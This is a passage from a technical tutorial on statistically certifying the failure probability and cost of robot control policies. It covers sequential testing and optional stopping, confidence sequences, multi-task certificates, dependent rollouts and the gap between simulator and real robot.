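2. Around each set of observed frequencies, define a confidence set of transition probabilities that are compatible with them. Make the sets wide enough that all of them contain the true probabilities at once, with probability at least 1−δ.
3. For a given policy, work backwards from the end of the run. At each step, compute the highest probability of exceeding the budget that any member of the relevant confidence set allows.
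4. Accept the policy if the result for the starting state is within the allowed violation probability.

The third step tracks the remaining safety budget as part of the state. It rounds the budget down and each cost up, so rounding can only make the certificate more conservative.

If every confidence set contains the true probabilities, the result is a valid upper bound for every policy in the class, including one the engineers pick after studying all the data. The correction for multiple comparisons therefore has to cover only the state-action pairs, not every policy. With 50 states and 3 actions, there are 150 pairs but about 7 × 10²³ policies, even counting only policies that depend on just the current state.

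The certificate can be loose, because step 3 assumes unfavorable probabilities at every time step. Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power network with a battery that could charge, discharge or stay idle. A policy could let the network exceed its overload budget in at most 15% of runs. With 1,500 samples per combination, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best deterministic policy in all 60. An alternative method that constrained the expected overload returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000.

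This approach suits small models better than robots with continuous states because it requires a finite table of states, a simulator that can start from any of them, and a known limit on how many next states each action can lead to. It also assumes a planner that can find a near-optimal policy among those that pass. Lu and Yi show that solving the underlying planning problem exactly is NP-hard.

For policies that involve chance, the method again uses a fresh batch of runs. An optimizer proposes a policy from sampled runs, and the method then estimates the policy's violation probability from the new batch. It accepts the policy if this estimate plus a margin is within the limit, and otherwise reports the case as unresolved.

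The validation step uses a Hoeffding-type margin. With a 5% limit, 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, it requires 18,445 new runs and accepts a policy that violates the budget in at most 4% of them. A Clopper–Pearson test could accept a policy with the same observed violation rate after about 1,350 runs.

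## Stopping early or adding rollouts after seeing results

All the tests so far require the number of rollouts, n, to be fixed before the first run. Engineers are often tempted to run another hundred if a policy narrowly fails, or to stop early if it starts well. Either choice makes n depend on the results, so a bound derived for a fixed n is no longer guaranteed to hold with its stated confidence.

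### A second chance to pass

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of at most 5%, with δ = 0.05, and a policy fails in exactly 5% of runs. The Clopper–Pearson test on 100 rollouts allows one failure, so the policy has a 3.7% chance of passing. If it doesn't pass, the engineers add another 100 rollouts and apply the test for 200, which allows four failures. The policy has a 1.6% chance of failing the first test and then passing the second, so its total chance of passing is 5.3%, which exceeds δ even though each test is valid alone.

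The excess grows with every further look at the data:

| Rollouts so far | Failures allowed | Chance of passing this look alone | Chance of having passed by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 200 | 4 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 300 | 8 | 3.4% | 7.1% |
| 400 | 12 | 3.6% | 8.4% |

The increase slows because successive looks share most of their rollouts, but it never stops. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if engineers recompute a standard interval such as Clopper–Pearson after every sample, it is certain to miss the true value at some point. With unlimited looks, a policy that fails in exactly 5% of runs is certain to pass eventually, and the chance that a worse policy passes approaches certainty as its failure rate gets closer to 5%. Six of the seven related verification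 methods that Kueffner and colleagues reviewed make this mistake by reusing the whole δ at each look.

Stopping early is sometimes harmless. If the plan is to run 200 rollouts and certify the controller if at most four fail, the engineers can stop at the fifth failure, because the verdict can no longer change. They can also stop for reasons unrelated to the results, but a time limit may not be such a reason. If a rollout ends early when the robot falls, the number of rollouts that fit into one night depends on how many failed.

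### Stopping when the interval is narrow

Some of the model-checking tools described earlier keep simulating until the confidence interval is narrow enough, which is unsound even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. Budde and colleagues computed the coverage of those intervals when the width is checked after every run, for a target half-width of 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. Coverage fell below 90% for some true probabilities.

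The procedure tends to stop early when the observed failure rate is close to 0 or 1, because the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrower there. A batch that by chance starts with few failures therefore stops before later failures can correct the estimate. At these settings, a batch with no failures stops after 29 rollouts with an upper limit of 9.8%, and a batch with one failure stops after 45 with a limit of 10.1%. If the true failure probability is 10.2%, both limits are too low, and the probability of getting one of these two outcomes is 7.0%, which exceeds the 5% error allowed at each end of a 90% interval.

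Coverage can fall much further for expected rewards, where tools apply the same stopping rule to a normal interval. In the same 44 benchmark cases, coverage was significantly below the 95% target in 16, and the lowest was 72.3%.

The simplest fix is to compute n beforehand from the worst case, an observed rate of one half. The 5-point interval then needs 290 runs. A two-stage plan can need fewer runs. It uses part of δ for a rough first interval, then uses the rest to choose the size of the second batch. If a first batch of 500 runs has 10 failures, an upper limit with an error rate of 0.01 is about 4%. A second batch of fewer than 2,000 runs is then enough for a half-width of 1 point at 95% confidence, compared with 9,701 in the worst case.

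### Dividing δ among planned looks

If the engineers know when they will want to check the results, they can divide δ among the checks, as they would among several candidate policies. They have to fix the schedule and each check's share of δ in advance.

Splitting the allowed error probability equally between looks often makes the final test stricter than necessary. With 0.025 for each of two looks, the policy passes with no failures in 100 rollouts or at most three in 200. With 0.01 for the first look and 0.04 for the second, it passes with none in 100 or at most four in 200. A fixed batch of 200 also allows at most four failures, so the early look doesn't make the final test stricter here. It saves few rollouts, though, since a policy that fails in 2% of runs stops at 100 only 13% of the time.

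Adding up the shares ignores the overlap between looks, but for a short schedule the engineers can compute the total error directly. A plan that allows one failure in 100 rollouts or three in 200 passes a policy with a 5% failure rate, right at the limit, 4.1% of the time, so it is also valid. The policy with a 2% failure rate now passes at 100 rollouts in 40% of tests, but its overall chance of passing drops from 64% to 54%.

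An open-ended schedule needs shares that shrink fast enough to add up to at most δ. Kueffner and colleagues show that if the share halves each time (δ/2, δ/4, and so on) and the looks are evenly spaced, the intervals never shrink to zero width. With a look every 100 rollouts, the limit stays above 0.69% even for a policy that never fails. Shares proportional to 1/i² for the i-th look do let the intervals shrink to zero width. After 10,000 rollouts without a failure, they give a limit of 0.13%, compared with 0.72% for halving and 0.03% for a fixed batch.

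### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's test, published in 1945, needs no schedule. The engineers choose two failure probabilities: one that should pass, say 2%, and one that must not, here 5%. They also choose δ and the acceptable chance β of rejecting a policy at the lower value, say 0.1. The test then tracks how much better 2% explains the results than 5%:

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
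2. After a success, multiply it by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. After a failure, multiply it by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4.
3. Accept the policy if the ratio reaches 1/δ = 20. Reject it if the ratio falls to β = 0.1. Otherwise run another rollout.

If the true failure probability is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1. The ratio therefore reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, however long the test runs, as in the betting bound on expected cost. Wald's own thresholds, (1−β)/δ and β/(1−δ), are 18 and 0.105 here. They end the test slightly sooner but control the two error rates only approximately.

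In the running example, two failures in 100 rollouts give a ratio of 3.4, so the test continues. It would accept the policy after another 58 rollouts without a failure.

The test has no error guarantee for policies whose failure probability lies between 2% and 5%, the *indifference zone*. This doesn't affect safety here, because every policy in the zone meets the requirement. Model checkers often center the zone on the limit instead. Budde and colleagues call the test sound only if users treat the zone's half-width as an allowed error. With a zone from 4% to 6%, a policy that fails in 5.5% of runs exceeds the 5% limit but may pass with probability greater than δ.

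For a policy with a 2% failure rate, the test takes roughly 215 rollouts on average, while a fixed batch with the same two targets takes 311. The average peaks at about 275 for policies with failure rates near 3.3%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer rollouts on average when the true failure rate equals either of the two chosen rates. A single test can still run far longer than average, so it makes sense to set a maximum number of rollouts and reject the policy if the test reaches it without a decision, which can't raise the rate of false acceptance.

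### Limits that hold at every sample size

Wald's test produces a decision but no upper limit on q. A *confidence sequence* gives a new upper limit after every rollout, and with probability at least 1−δ all of these limits are correct at once. The engineers can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, or resume a test they had ended. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), Howard, Ramdas and colleagues trace the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

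One construction runs a version of Wald's test against every candidate q. In place of the fixed 2%, it uses a prediction from the rollouts so far, for example

(1 + failures so far) / (50 + rollouts so far),

which starts at 2% and adapts. After each rollout, the ratio for a candidate q is multiplied by the predicted probability of the outcome and divided by its probability under q. Once the ratio reaches 1/δ, that q is ruled out for good. Kueffner and colleagues describe this as the natural counterpart of Clopper–Pearson.

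For 2 failures in 100 rollouts, the upper limit is 8.2%, compared with 6.16% for a fixed batch. The engineers must choose the prediction rule in advance, and a poor choice makes the limit looser but still valid. If the rule starts at 50% instead, with 1 and 2 as its constants, the limit is 11.3%.

The next table shows how many rollouts each method needs to certify a 5% limit at δ = 0.05:

| Method | Fixed in advance | No failures | Two failures |
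|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | δ, n | 59 | 124 |
| Wald's test, 2% against 5% | δ, β, both probabilities | 97 | 158 |
| Confidence sequence | δ, prediction rule | 77 | 169 |

The comparison somewhat favors the first row, because an engineer who planned 59 rollouts and saw two failures could not have continued to 124.

Confidence sequences also exist for expected cost, including the betting bound and one that Howard and colleagues derive, which adapts to the variance of costs within a known range. They report that intervals that allow stopping at any time can be less than twice as wide as the usual ones. Since width shrinks with the square root of n, the same precision could take up to about four times as many rollouts. A fixed n is probably the better choice for a simulator that runs overnight, while the flexible methods are more useful when each run takes a person's time.

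### Comparing two policies on hardware

Roboticists have adopted sequential tests mainly for hardware trials, mostly to decide whether a new policy beats an old one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test for trials that end in success or failure. The evaluator fixes the error rate and a maximum number of trials per policy. A computer then works out whether to stop or continue for each possible pair of success counts at each stage. It spreads the error rate evenly over the permitted trials and makes the set of pairs that stop the test as large as that limit allows.

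In simulated comparisons, rerunning an ordinary fixed-sample test (Barnard's) after each trial broke the 5% error limit, and STEP kept to it. The results on robot tasks were:

| Task | Success rates | Trials run per policy | STEP decided after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel (hardware) | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Put a carrot on a plate (hardware) | 68% and 76% | 100 | no decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel (simulation) | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
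| Put an eggplant in a basket (simulation) | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes (simulation) | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

On the three simulated tasks together, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, 29% to 32% fewer than the 554 and 578 needed by two earlier sequential tests. Raising the maximum number of trials from 50 to 500 delayed the towel decision only from 19 trials to 23. Policies with similar success rates still take many trials to compare. If the carrot policies' true success rates were the observed ones, settling the comparison would require a maximum of about 500 trials.

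A success-or-failure score treats a robot that completes 90% of a task like one that never moves. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, therefore extended the comparison to any score between 0 and 1, with a test called N-SCORE. It again works like a bet. After each pair of trials, the evidence is multiplied by

1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score),

where ξ, between 0 and 1, may depend on earlier trials only. The test declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 1/δ. If the new policy is no better on average, this happens with probability at most δ, for the same reason as in Wald's test. The paper's main theorem is printed the other way around, as a bound on the chance that a declared improvement is false, which doesn't follow from the proof.

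On five simulated manipulation tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, N-SCORE with partial credit used 598 trials, and STEP with only success-or-failure scores used 1,280. On five hardware tasks with a budget of 500, the totals were 286 and 376. Most of this gain comes from partial credit, because an older betting method given the same scores used 604 trials in simulation and 260 on hardware. With continuous scores, however, N-SCORE separated four policies in 1,419 trials, while the older method used 1,881 and left one pair undecided.

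Partial credit also changes the measure from how often a policy finishes the task to how much of it the policy completes on average. A policy that always completes 90% of the task but never finishes has a higher average score than one that finishes half the time and otherwise does nothing.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines these pairwise tests to rank more than two policies. When one comparison is settled, the method reassigns its share of δ to the undecided ones, and it directs new trials towards policies whose comparisons look easiest to settle next. The probability of any wrong ordering stays below the chosen limit, even if the evaluator stops early with a partial ranking. The paper reports up to 50% fewer hardware trials than existing rigorous methods. Simulation results can guide the order of testing, and misleading ones lead to extra trials but don't invalidate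 the ranking.

### A better policy can still miss the requirement

None of these comparisons tests a safety requirement. The better towel-folding policy failed in 4 of its 50 trials. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is 17.4%, so it would not meet even a 15% requirement. Yet 19 trials were enough to show that it was better than the other policy.

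Comparing a new policy with an old one can certify the new one if the old one already has a certificate. If the old policy fails in at most 5% of runs and the new one fails less often, the new one also meets the 5% limit. The probability of wrongly certifying the new policy is at most the sum of the error rates of the old certificate and the comparison. This approach rarely saves trials, because it takes many to tell two low failure rates apart.

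The direct way is to replace the old policy's score in the N-SCORE formula with the required success rate, 0.95. Each success then multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.05ξ, and each failure multiplies it by 1 − 0.95ξ. With ξ = 0.63, these multipliers are 1.03 and 0.4, the same as in Wald's test of a 2% failure rate against 5%.

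## What population the rollouts are drawn from

Every rollout is a draw from a distribution that the engineers chose, and the certificate applies only to that distribution. The distribution includes the starting states, the disturbances during a run, physical parameters such as mass and friction, the tasks and the time horizon.

Suppose a delivery robot never fails on a dry floor and fails in half its runs on a wet one. If the simulator makes 2% of floors wet, the failure probability q is 1%. A customer whose floors are always wet will see the robot fail half the time, even if the certificate is valid. Engineers who expect such customers can run a separate batch on wet floors and publish a separate limit for it.

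A certificate covers only the time horizon of its rollouts, which is easy to overlook. A certificate for one-minute runs doesn't cover a ten-minute run, because the second minute starts in whatever state the robot reached at the end of the first, and the starting distribution may never produce that state. The MuJoCo rollouts of Vincent and colleagues lasted 20 time steps, so their failure limit for the ant doesn't cover later steps.

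### Two fleets with the same failure probability

Sensor noise and gusts of wind are new on every run. The exact mass of a robot's arm or a badly seated cable may be just as unknown to the engineers, but it stays the same each time that robot runs. A single failure probability doesn't distinguish between these cases, as two invented fleets show:

| | Every robot fails in 1% of runs | 1% of robots always fail |
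|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of a random robot on a random run | 1% | 1% |
| Average number of failures per owner in 100 missions | 1 | 1 |
| Owners with no failure in 100 missions | 37% | 99% |
| Owners whose robot never works | practically none | 1% |

If the engineers draw a new robot for every rollout, the number of failures has the same binomial distribution in both fleets, so they can't distinguish the fleets however many rollouts they run. They can distinguish them by running each robot twice, because both runs fail for one robot in 10,000 in the first column and for one in 100 in the second.

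Vincent and colleagues have the simulator draw uncertain parameters from a distribution. This suits a fleet whose robots vary according to that distribution. For a single robot with an unknown friction coefficient, the distribution describes the engineers' uncertainty, and a 1% failure probability may mean a 1% chance that this robot fails every time. The VaR limits from the Shadow Hand experiment apply to a stream of varied eggs, so a hand that keeps turning the same egg could do much better or much worse than its limit.

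Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, treat predictions for a new subject and for a subject already in the data as separate problems. The same distinction applies to robots. If one robot completes 299 independent runs without a failure, the engineers can certify with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of runs, but they have learned almost nothing about the failure rate of the next robot off the production line.

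### Certifying that most tasks go well

When conditions stay fixed for a while, a useful requirement often contains two probabilities. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe et al., 2021) gives the example of a drone that carries a payload across a valley. Wind makes each flight uncertain, and the weather affects how much. The drone must succeed with at least a chosen probability on at least 90% of days.

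In their method, a model checker computes the success probability for each sampled day, so the only sampling error comes from the choice of days. The drone may use a different strategy each day, since its operators can observe the weather before it flies. The result is therefore the share of days on which a good enough strategy exists, which can be much higher than the share on which one fixed policy is good enough.

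With a black-box simulator, the engineers have to estimate the success probability within each day or task as well. Suppose they want to certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of tasks succeed with probability at least 0.9. They can proceed as follows:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random and run 200 rollouts on each.
2. Flag a task if more than 12 of its rollouts fail. A task with a success probability below 0.9 escapes the flag with probability at most β = 3.2%.
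3. Count the flagged tasks and compute the Clopper–Pearson limit q̄ on the probability that a random task gets a flag.

If a share r of all tasks falls short, a random task gets a flag with probability at least r(1−β). The tasks are independent draws, so with 95% confidence

r ≤ q̄/(1−β).

With one flagged task in 100, q̄ is 4.66% and r is at most 4.81%, which meets the requirement. With two, it doesn't.

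Other plans need far fewer rollouts but demand a nearly perfect policy. The last column gives the chance of passing for a policy that fails in 3% of runs on every task, which meets the requirement comfortably:

| Tasks | Rollouts on each | Failures allowed on each | Flags allowed | Total rollouts | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 598 | practically zero |
| 62 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 1,798 | practically zero |
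| 100 | 200 | 12 | 1 | 20,000 | 81% |

The plan with one rollout per task works because 598 runs without a failure certify a pooled failure probability of at most 0.5%. If more than 5% of tasks each had a failure probability above 10%, the pooled probability would exceed 0.5%. But a policy with a pooled failure probability of 3% can't pass this way. It might fail in 3% of runs on every task, or in half the runs on 6% of tasks and never on the others, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases.

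### The 2026 method for multi-task policies

Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one policy for many tasks, where each task is an environment with its own dynamics, goal and starting conditions. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak et al., 2021) gives probabilistic guarantees for new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) objects that this earlier analysis assumes the policy's performance on each sampled task is known exactly, whereas in practice it has to be estimated from a finite number of rollouts.

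Their method uses n random tasks, m rollouts on each, and a threshold B that average performance on each task should reach. It certifies with confidence 1−δ that at most a fraction ε of all tasks miss the threshold. Error arises both within tasks and across them.

Within each task, the method computes a lower limit on performance that is wrong with probability at most β. For success rates this is the Clopper–Pearson limit, and for bounded rewards it can be an empirical Bernstein limit. Let k be the number of tasks whose limit is below B.

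Across tasks, the theorem allows up to j of the other n−k limits to be wrong. If no more than j are wrong, at most k+j of the sampled tasks miss the threshold. The share ε is then the solution of

Bin(k+j; n, ε) = δ/(n+1) − Pr[more than j of the n−k limits are wrong],

where the last probability assumes that each limit is wrong with probability β. Dividing δ by n+1 pays for trying every value of j and keeping the lowest ε.

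The experiments used β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. With 200 tasks, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can be 2%, which exceeds δ, so the method can't require all of them to be right. With j = 2, the chance of more than two wrong limits is about one in a million. If every limit is at or above B, the equation gives ε = 7.1%.

The theorem is valid but looser than it needs to be. A lower limit below B acts as a flag, so the formula r ≤ q̄/(1−β) applies here too, and it needs neither j nor the division by n+1. The next table shows the best certificate that a flawless policy could earn with the budgets in the experiments, if the outcome is success or failure:

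| Tasks × rollouts | Highest success rate that can serve as B | Share of tasks certified by the theorem | Share certified by the flag count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 100 | 91.2% | 79.9% | 91.2% |
| 100 × 300 | 97.0% | 88.2% | 95.5% |
| 200 × 1,000 | 99.1% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

The engineers need more rollouts per task to show that a task meets a higher threshold, and more tasks to certify a larger share of them. With these settings, certifying 95% of tasks takes about 300 tasks by the theorem or 90 by counting flags, however many rollouts the engineers run on each.

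Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method in four settings:

- **BridgeWorld:** an agent crosses a grid by one of two slippery bridges. The chance of slipping varies by task, from 20% to 30% on the left bridge and from 0% to 20% on the right.
- **Cheetah and Walker:** simulated robots learn to run or walk while their mass and body size vary between roughly 0.4 and 2.7 times the standard values.
- **Zones:** a robot with a lidar sensor follows instructions to visit colored zones in a given order while avoiding others.

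BridgeWorld used 200 tasks with 1,000 rollouts each, and the other settings used all three budgets in the table. The certificates correctly ranked the longer route over the right bridge as safer. Runs numbering 10 million per environment gave a reference estimate of the share of tasks that reached each threshold. The certified share, averaged over ten repetitions, stayed below this estimate and was close to it where most tasks met the threshold. Ten repetitions are too few to check an error rate of 1%, so the assurance comes from the proof. The experiments show that the certificates are tight enough to be useful.

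*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) had already handled the same two layers for models with finitely many states. Its method uses simulated runs to estimate a range for every transition probability, then computes the policy's worst performance within those ranges. For a drone flying among obstacles, it sampled 300 sets of wind conditions, with up to a million flights in each, and certified with 99% confidence that at most 2.7% of conditions give a success probability below 71%. In BridgeWorld, the 2026 method gave tighter certificates from the same data. Its advantage grew on a larger grid because the earlier method has to divide its error allowance among all the transitions.

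### When rollouts are not independent

The two-level methods keep track of which rollouts belong to which task. Engineers who pool the rollouts and treat them all as IID can get a badly wrong certificate. For example, suppose that 10% of the robots in a fleet always fail. If 300 runs produce no failures, the usual formula gives a limit of 1% on q, although the true value is 10%. How often this happens depends on how many robots the engineers tested:

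| Robots | Runs on each | Chance that none of the 300 runs fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 90% |
| 10 | 30 | 35% |
| 30 | 10 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.003% |

The same thing happens whenever rollouts share a random draw. If a simulator generates 20 buildings and runs the robot 50 times in each, the 1,000 runs include only 20 independent draws of a building.

Cutting one long run into segments is a more extreme case. An hour of walking gives 360 ten-second segments, but they all share one floor, one sensor calibration and one battery, and each starts in the state where the last one ended. Akella and Ames made this mistake with the time steps of their quadruped runs. Vincent and colleagues avoided it by treating the whole trajectory as one sample.

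Simulator state can also carry over by accident from one run to the next. A reset may put the robot back at its starting point but leave a box where the robot pushed it, or a policy with internal memory may keep what it stored in the previous run. A program may draw the friction coefficient when it starts instead of at every reset, so every run in the batch has the same friction. In parallel simulation, if 200 runs start together and the engineers keep the first 100 to finish, they favor short runs, and runs that end in a fall are often short.

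Engineers with grouped data who want a limit for a new robot or building can pick one run at random from each group. Dunn and colleagues prove that this gives an IID sample, though it discards most of the data. They also combine the results of many such picks, which makes the limit more stable but doubles the error rate they can guarantee. In practice, the error rate stayed close to the original target.

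Schnitzer and colleagues likewise say that a guarantee about a single run on a new task can use only one rollout per task. For the failure probability, however, engineers can treat each task's observed failure rate as one score between 0 and 1. If every task gets the same number of rollouts, these scores are IID with expected value q, so the bounds on expected cost apply. Extra rollouts per task help little if most of the variation is between tasks.

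### From one run to many missions

A limit on the failure probability of one run also gives a limit for a whole series. If each of N missions fails with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1−q)^N.

This rises with q, so the engineers can insert the upper limit q̄ and keep the same confidence level. In the running example, the limit of 6.16% for one run becomes 47% for ten. Much lower limits also add up quickly:

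| Missions | Chance of at least one failure, q = 1% | Chance of at least one failure, q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

The engineers need about 58,000 rollouts without a failure to certify, with 95% confidence, that 1,000 missions will all succeed with probability at least 95%.

The formula assumes that every mission is an independent draw from the simulator's population, which rules out wear and hidden faults that persist between missions. In the fleet where 1% of robots always fail, the formula predicts that 63% of owners will see at least one failure in 100 missions, but only 1% do. Persistent differences between robots always make the predicted probability too high for a randomly chosen owner, though it is still too low for the owner of a robot that fails more often than average.

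Wear can have the opposite effect. If a part breaks on every hundredth mission and the owner then replaces it, the long-run failure rate is 1%, but any 100 missions in a row are certain to include a failure. A simpler upper limit on the probability of at least one failure in N missions is N times q, which holds for any dependence between missions as long as each mission individually has a failure probability of at most q. At q = 1%, this limit is 10% for 10 missions, slightly above the formula's 9.6%, but 100% for 100 missions.

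When faults persist, a two-level certificate can give a much better limit. Suppose engineers have certified that at least 95% of robots fail in at most 0.1% of runs, and suppose each robot's missions are independent. Over 100 missions, a robot that meets the 0.1% limit has at most a 9.5% chance of failing at least once. For a randomly chosen robot, the chance is at most 5% + 95% × 9.5%, or 14%. Under the same certificate, the pooled failure probability could be as high as 5.1%, and applying the formula for independent missions to that figure would give 99.5%.

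## When the simulator differs from the real robot

A simulator can draw its floors, masses and tasks from the right population and still get the physics wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) traces many of the errors to simplifications that keep simulators fast. Simulated robot links are usually perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate under load. Simulated contacts are often reduced to single points or to springs and dampers, which can make a grasp slip or hold when the real one wouldn't. Few simulators model the battery, so a simulated motor keeps its full torque when a real one would weaken. Small numerical errors also accumulate, so long runs tend to drift further from reality than short ones.

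The survey separates the *reality gap*, the differences between the simulator and the real world, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well one policy does in each. A policy that tolerates errors can perform equally well in both, even if the simulator is crude, but one that an optimizer tuned in simulation may depend on a flaw in the simulated physics and fail on hardware. The performance gap is the relevant one here because a certificate concerns one policy's costs.

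### A distance between two cost distributions

Vincent and colleagues measure the *simulator gap*, α, by comparing the CDF of the trajectory cost in simulation with the CDF on the real robot:

α = the largest value, over all costs y, of CDF_sim(y) − CDF_real(y).

Statisticians call this the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Suppose the true distributions for the policy in the running example were as follows:

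| Cost | Share of simulated runs | Share of real runs | CDF_sim | CDF_real | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8% | 10% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The largest difference is 0.05, so α is 0.05. Only differences where the real robot does worse count, so α would be zero if the real robot's CDF were at or above the simulated one at every cost.

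For a 0-or-1 outcome, α is how much the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one, here 3 percentage points. If a run fails exactly when its cost passes some threshold, this difference can't be larger than the α for the whole cost distribution.

The distance measures how much probability moves, but not how far. If every simulated run cost 1 and every real run cost 1.01, α would be 1, the worst possible value. Engineers can avoid this by adding a small allowance, such as 0.01, to every simulated cost before comparing it with the real costs. Conversely, moving 5% of runs from a cost of 1 to a cost of 1,000 gives an α of only 0.05. The limits on expected cost and CVaR therefore need a cost ceiling that holds for both the simulator and the real robot.

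### How confidence falls when engineers ignore the gap

Take any cost at which the simulated CDF reaches τ+α. The real CDF is at least τ there, so

VaR(τ) of the real cost ≤ VaR(τ+α) of the simulated cost.

If an engineer ignores the gap and picks the rank k for level τ, the recorded cost J(k) is at or above the simulated VaR at the higher level τ+α with probability at least Bin(k−1; n, τ+α). The guaranteed confidence for the real robot falls to this lower bound.

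The limits on expected cost and CVaR rely on a DKW band with margin ε below the observed CDF. A gap of α leaves a margin of ε−α for sampling error, so the error rate rises from δ to

e^(−2n(ε−α)²).

Like the DKW inequality, this formula requires the new error rate to be at most 0.5. In the running example, that means an α of at most about 0.063. The condition printed in the paper is too loose, because it would allow an α of 0.107, where the formula gives an error rate of 96%.

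For the failure probability, the remaining confidence also depends on the simulated failure probability, which the engineers don't know, so the last column of the next table assumes a value of 2%. All the figures are for 100 rollouts and δ = 0.05.

| Gap α | VaR at τ = 0.9 | Expected cost or CVaR | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
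| 0.02 | 91.0% | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.03 | 83.7% | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| 0.05 | 56.4% | 64.9% | 32.3% |

Running more rollouts weakens the guarantee for the real robot. With a gap of 0.02, going from 100 rollouts to 1,000 lowers the guaranteed confidence from 87.7% to about 50% for expected cost, and from 91% to about 30% for VaR. This happens because more rollouts bring the limits closer to the simulator's true values, which leaves less margin for the simulator's error.

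A bound from a looser method, such as Hoeffding's inequality in place of Clopper–Pearson, would still hold with a larger gap between simulator and robot. Vincent and colleagues advise against choosing a looser method to gain this tolerance, and prefer to start from the tight bound and add an explicit allowance for the gap.

### Limits that allow for the gap

If the engineers know that the gap is at most α, a small change to each formula restores the full confidence of 1−δ:

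- For VaR, use the ranked-list rule at level τ+α instead of τ.
- For expected cost and CVaR, replace the margin ε by ε+α, which moves an extra fraction α of the probability to the ceiling.
- For the failure probability, add α to the Clopper–Pearson limit.

The VaR rule follows from the inequality between the two quantiles. The second rule holds because the real CDF is at most α below the simulated CDF, which, with probability 1−δ, is at most ε below the observed CDF. The third holds because the real failure probability is at most the simulated one plus α.

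The next table applies these rules to the running example with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The last column shows the values the limits would approach if the engineers kept adding rollouts and the recorded proportions stayed the same.

| Measure | Limit for the simulator | Limit for the real robot | Limit for the real robot, unlimited rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 6.2% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
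| VaR at τ = 0.9 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Expected cost | 2.40 | 2.85 | 1.75 |
| CVaR at τ = 0.8 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 4.75 |

The VaR limit jumps to 8 because the rule now uses the 99th of the 100 sorted costs instead of the 96th. The jump is partly due to the sample size. With 200 rollouts in the same proportions, the limit would be the 196th cost, which is 3.

Running more simulations does not remove the allowance from the other three limits. With α = 0.05, the limit on the real failure probability is still 5.0003% after a million simulated rollouts without a failure, so a policy could never pass a test that requires at most 5%. With α = 0.01, a policy could pass that test after 74 failure-free rollouts, compared with the 59 needed with no allowance.

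The allowance α affects tail measures most. At τ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, engineers need at least 600 rollouts to bring the CVaR limit below the ceiling, compared with 150 for a perfect simulator. If α is 1−τ or more, neither the VaR nor the CVaR limit can fall below the ceiling.

### Testing the formulas with the wrong starting states

Vincent and colleagues tested both sets of formulas in MuJoCo, using a second simulation as the "real" robot so they could measure the gap between the two directly. The starting states had a different standard deviation in each simulation. For each standard deviation they tried, they estimated the true value from 10,000 runs and computed 1,000 bounds from fresh batches of runs.

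On the Half Cheetah they computed ordinary VaR limits and recorded how often these held for the "real" robot. The observed confidence was always above the level that the formula guarantees. The formula was pessimistic when the real starting states varied less than the simulated ones. The limits then held more often than with a perfect simulator, although α was above zero and the guaranteed confidence fell. (One sentence in the figure's caption states the direction the other way round, but the rest of the paper agrees on this one.)

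A likely reason is that a smaller spread produces fewer very low-cost runs as well as fewer very high-cost ones. Having fewer low-cost runs lowers the real CDF at low costs, which is enough to make α positive but does not affect an upper quantile. Vincent and colleagues note that the guarantee would be tighter if the engineers knew the exact level at which the simulated VaR equals the real one and used it in place of τ+α.

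The Ant experiment tested limits on the failure probability with allowances of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. Whenever the true difference in failure probability was within the allowance, the limits held at least as often as guaranteed. This confirms the algebra and the code. Neither experiment involved a physical robot, so they don't show how large α is in practice.

### Estimating the gap from real trials

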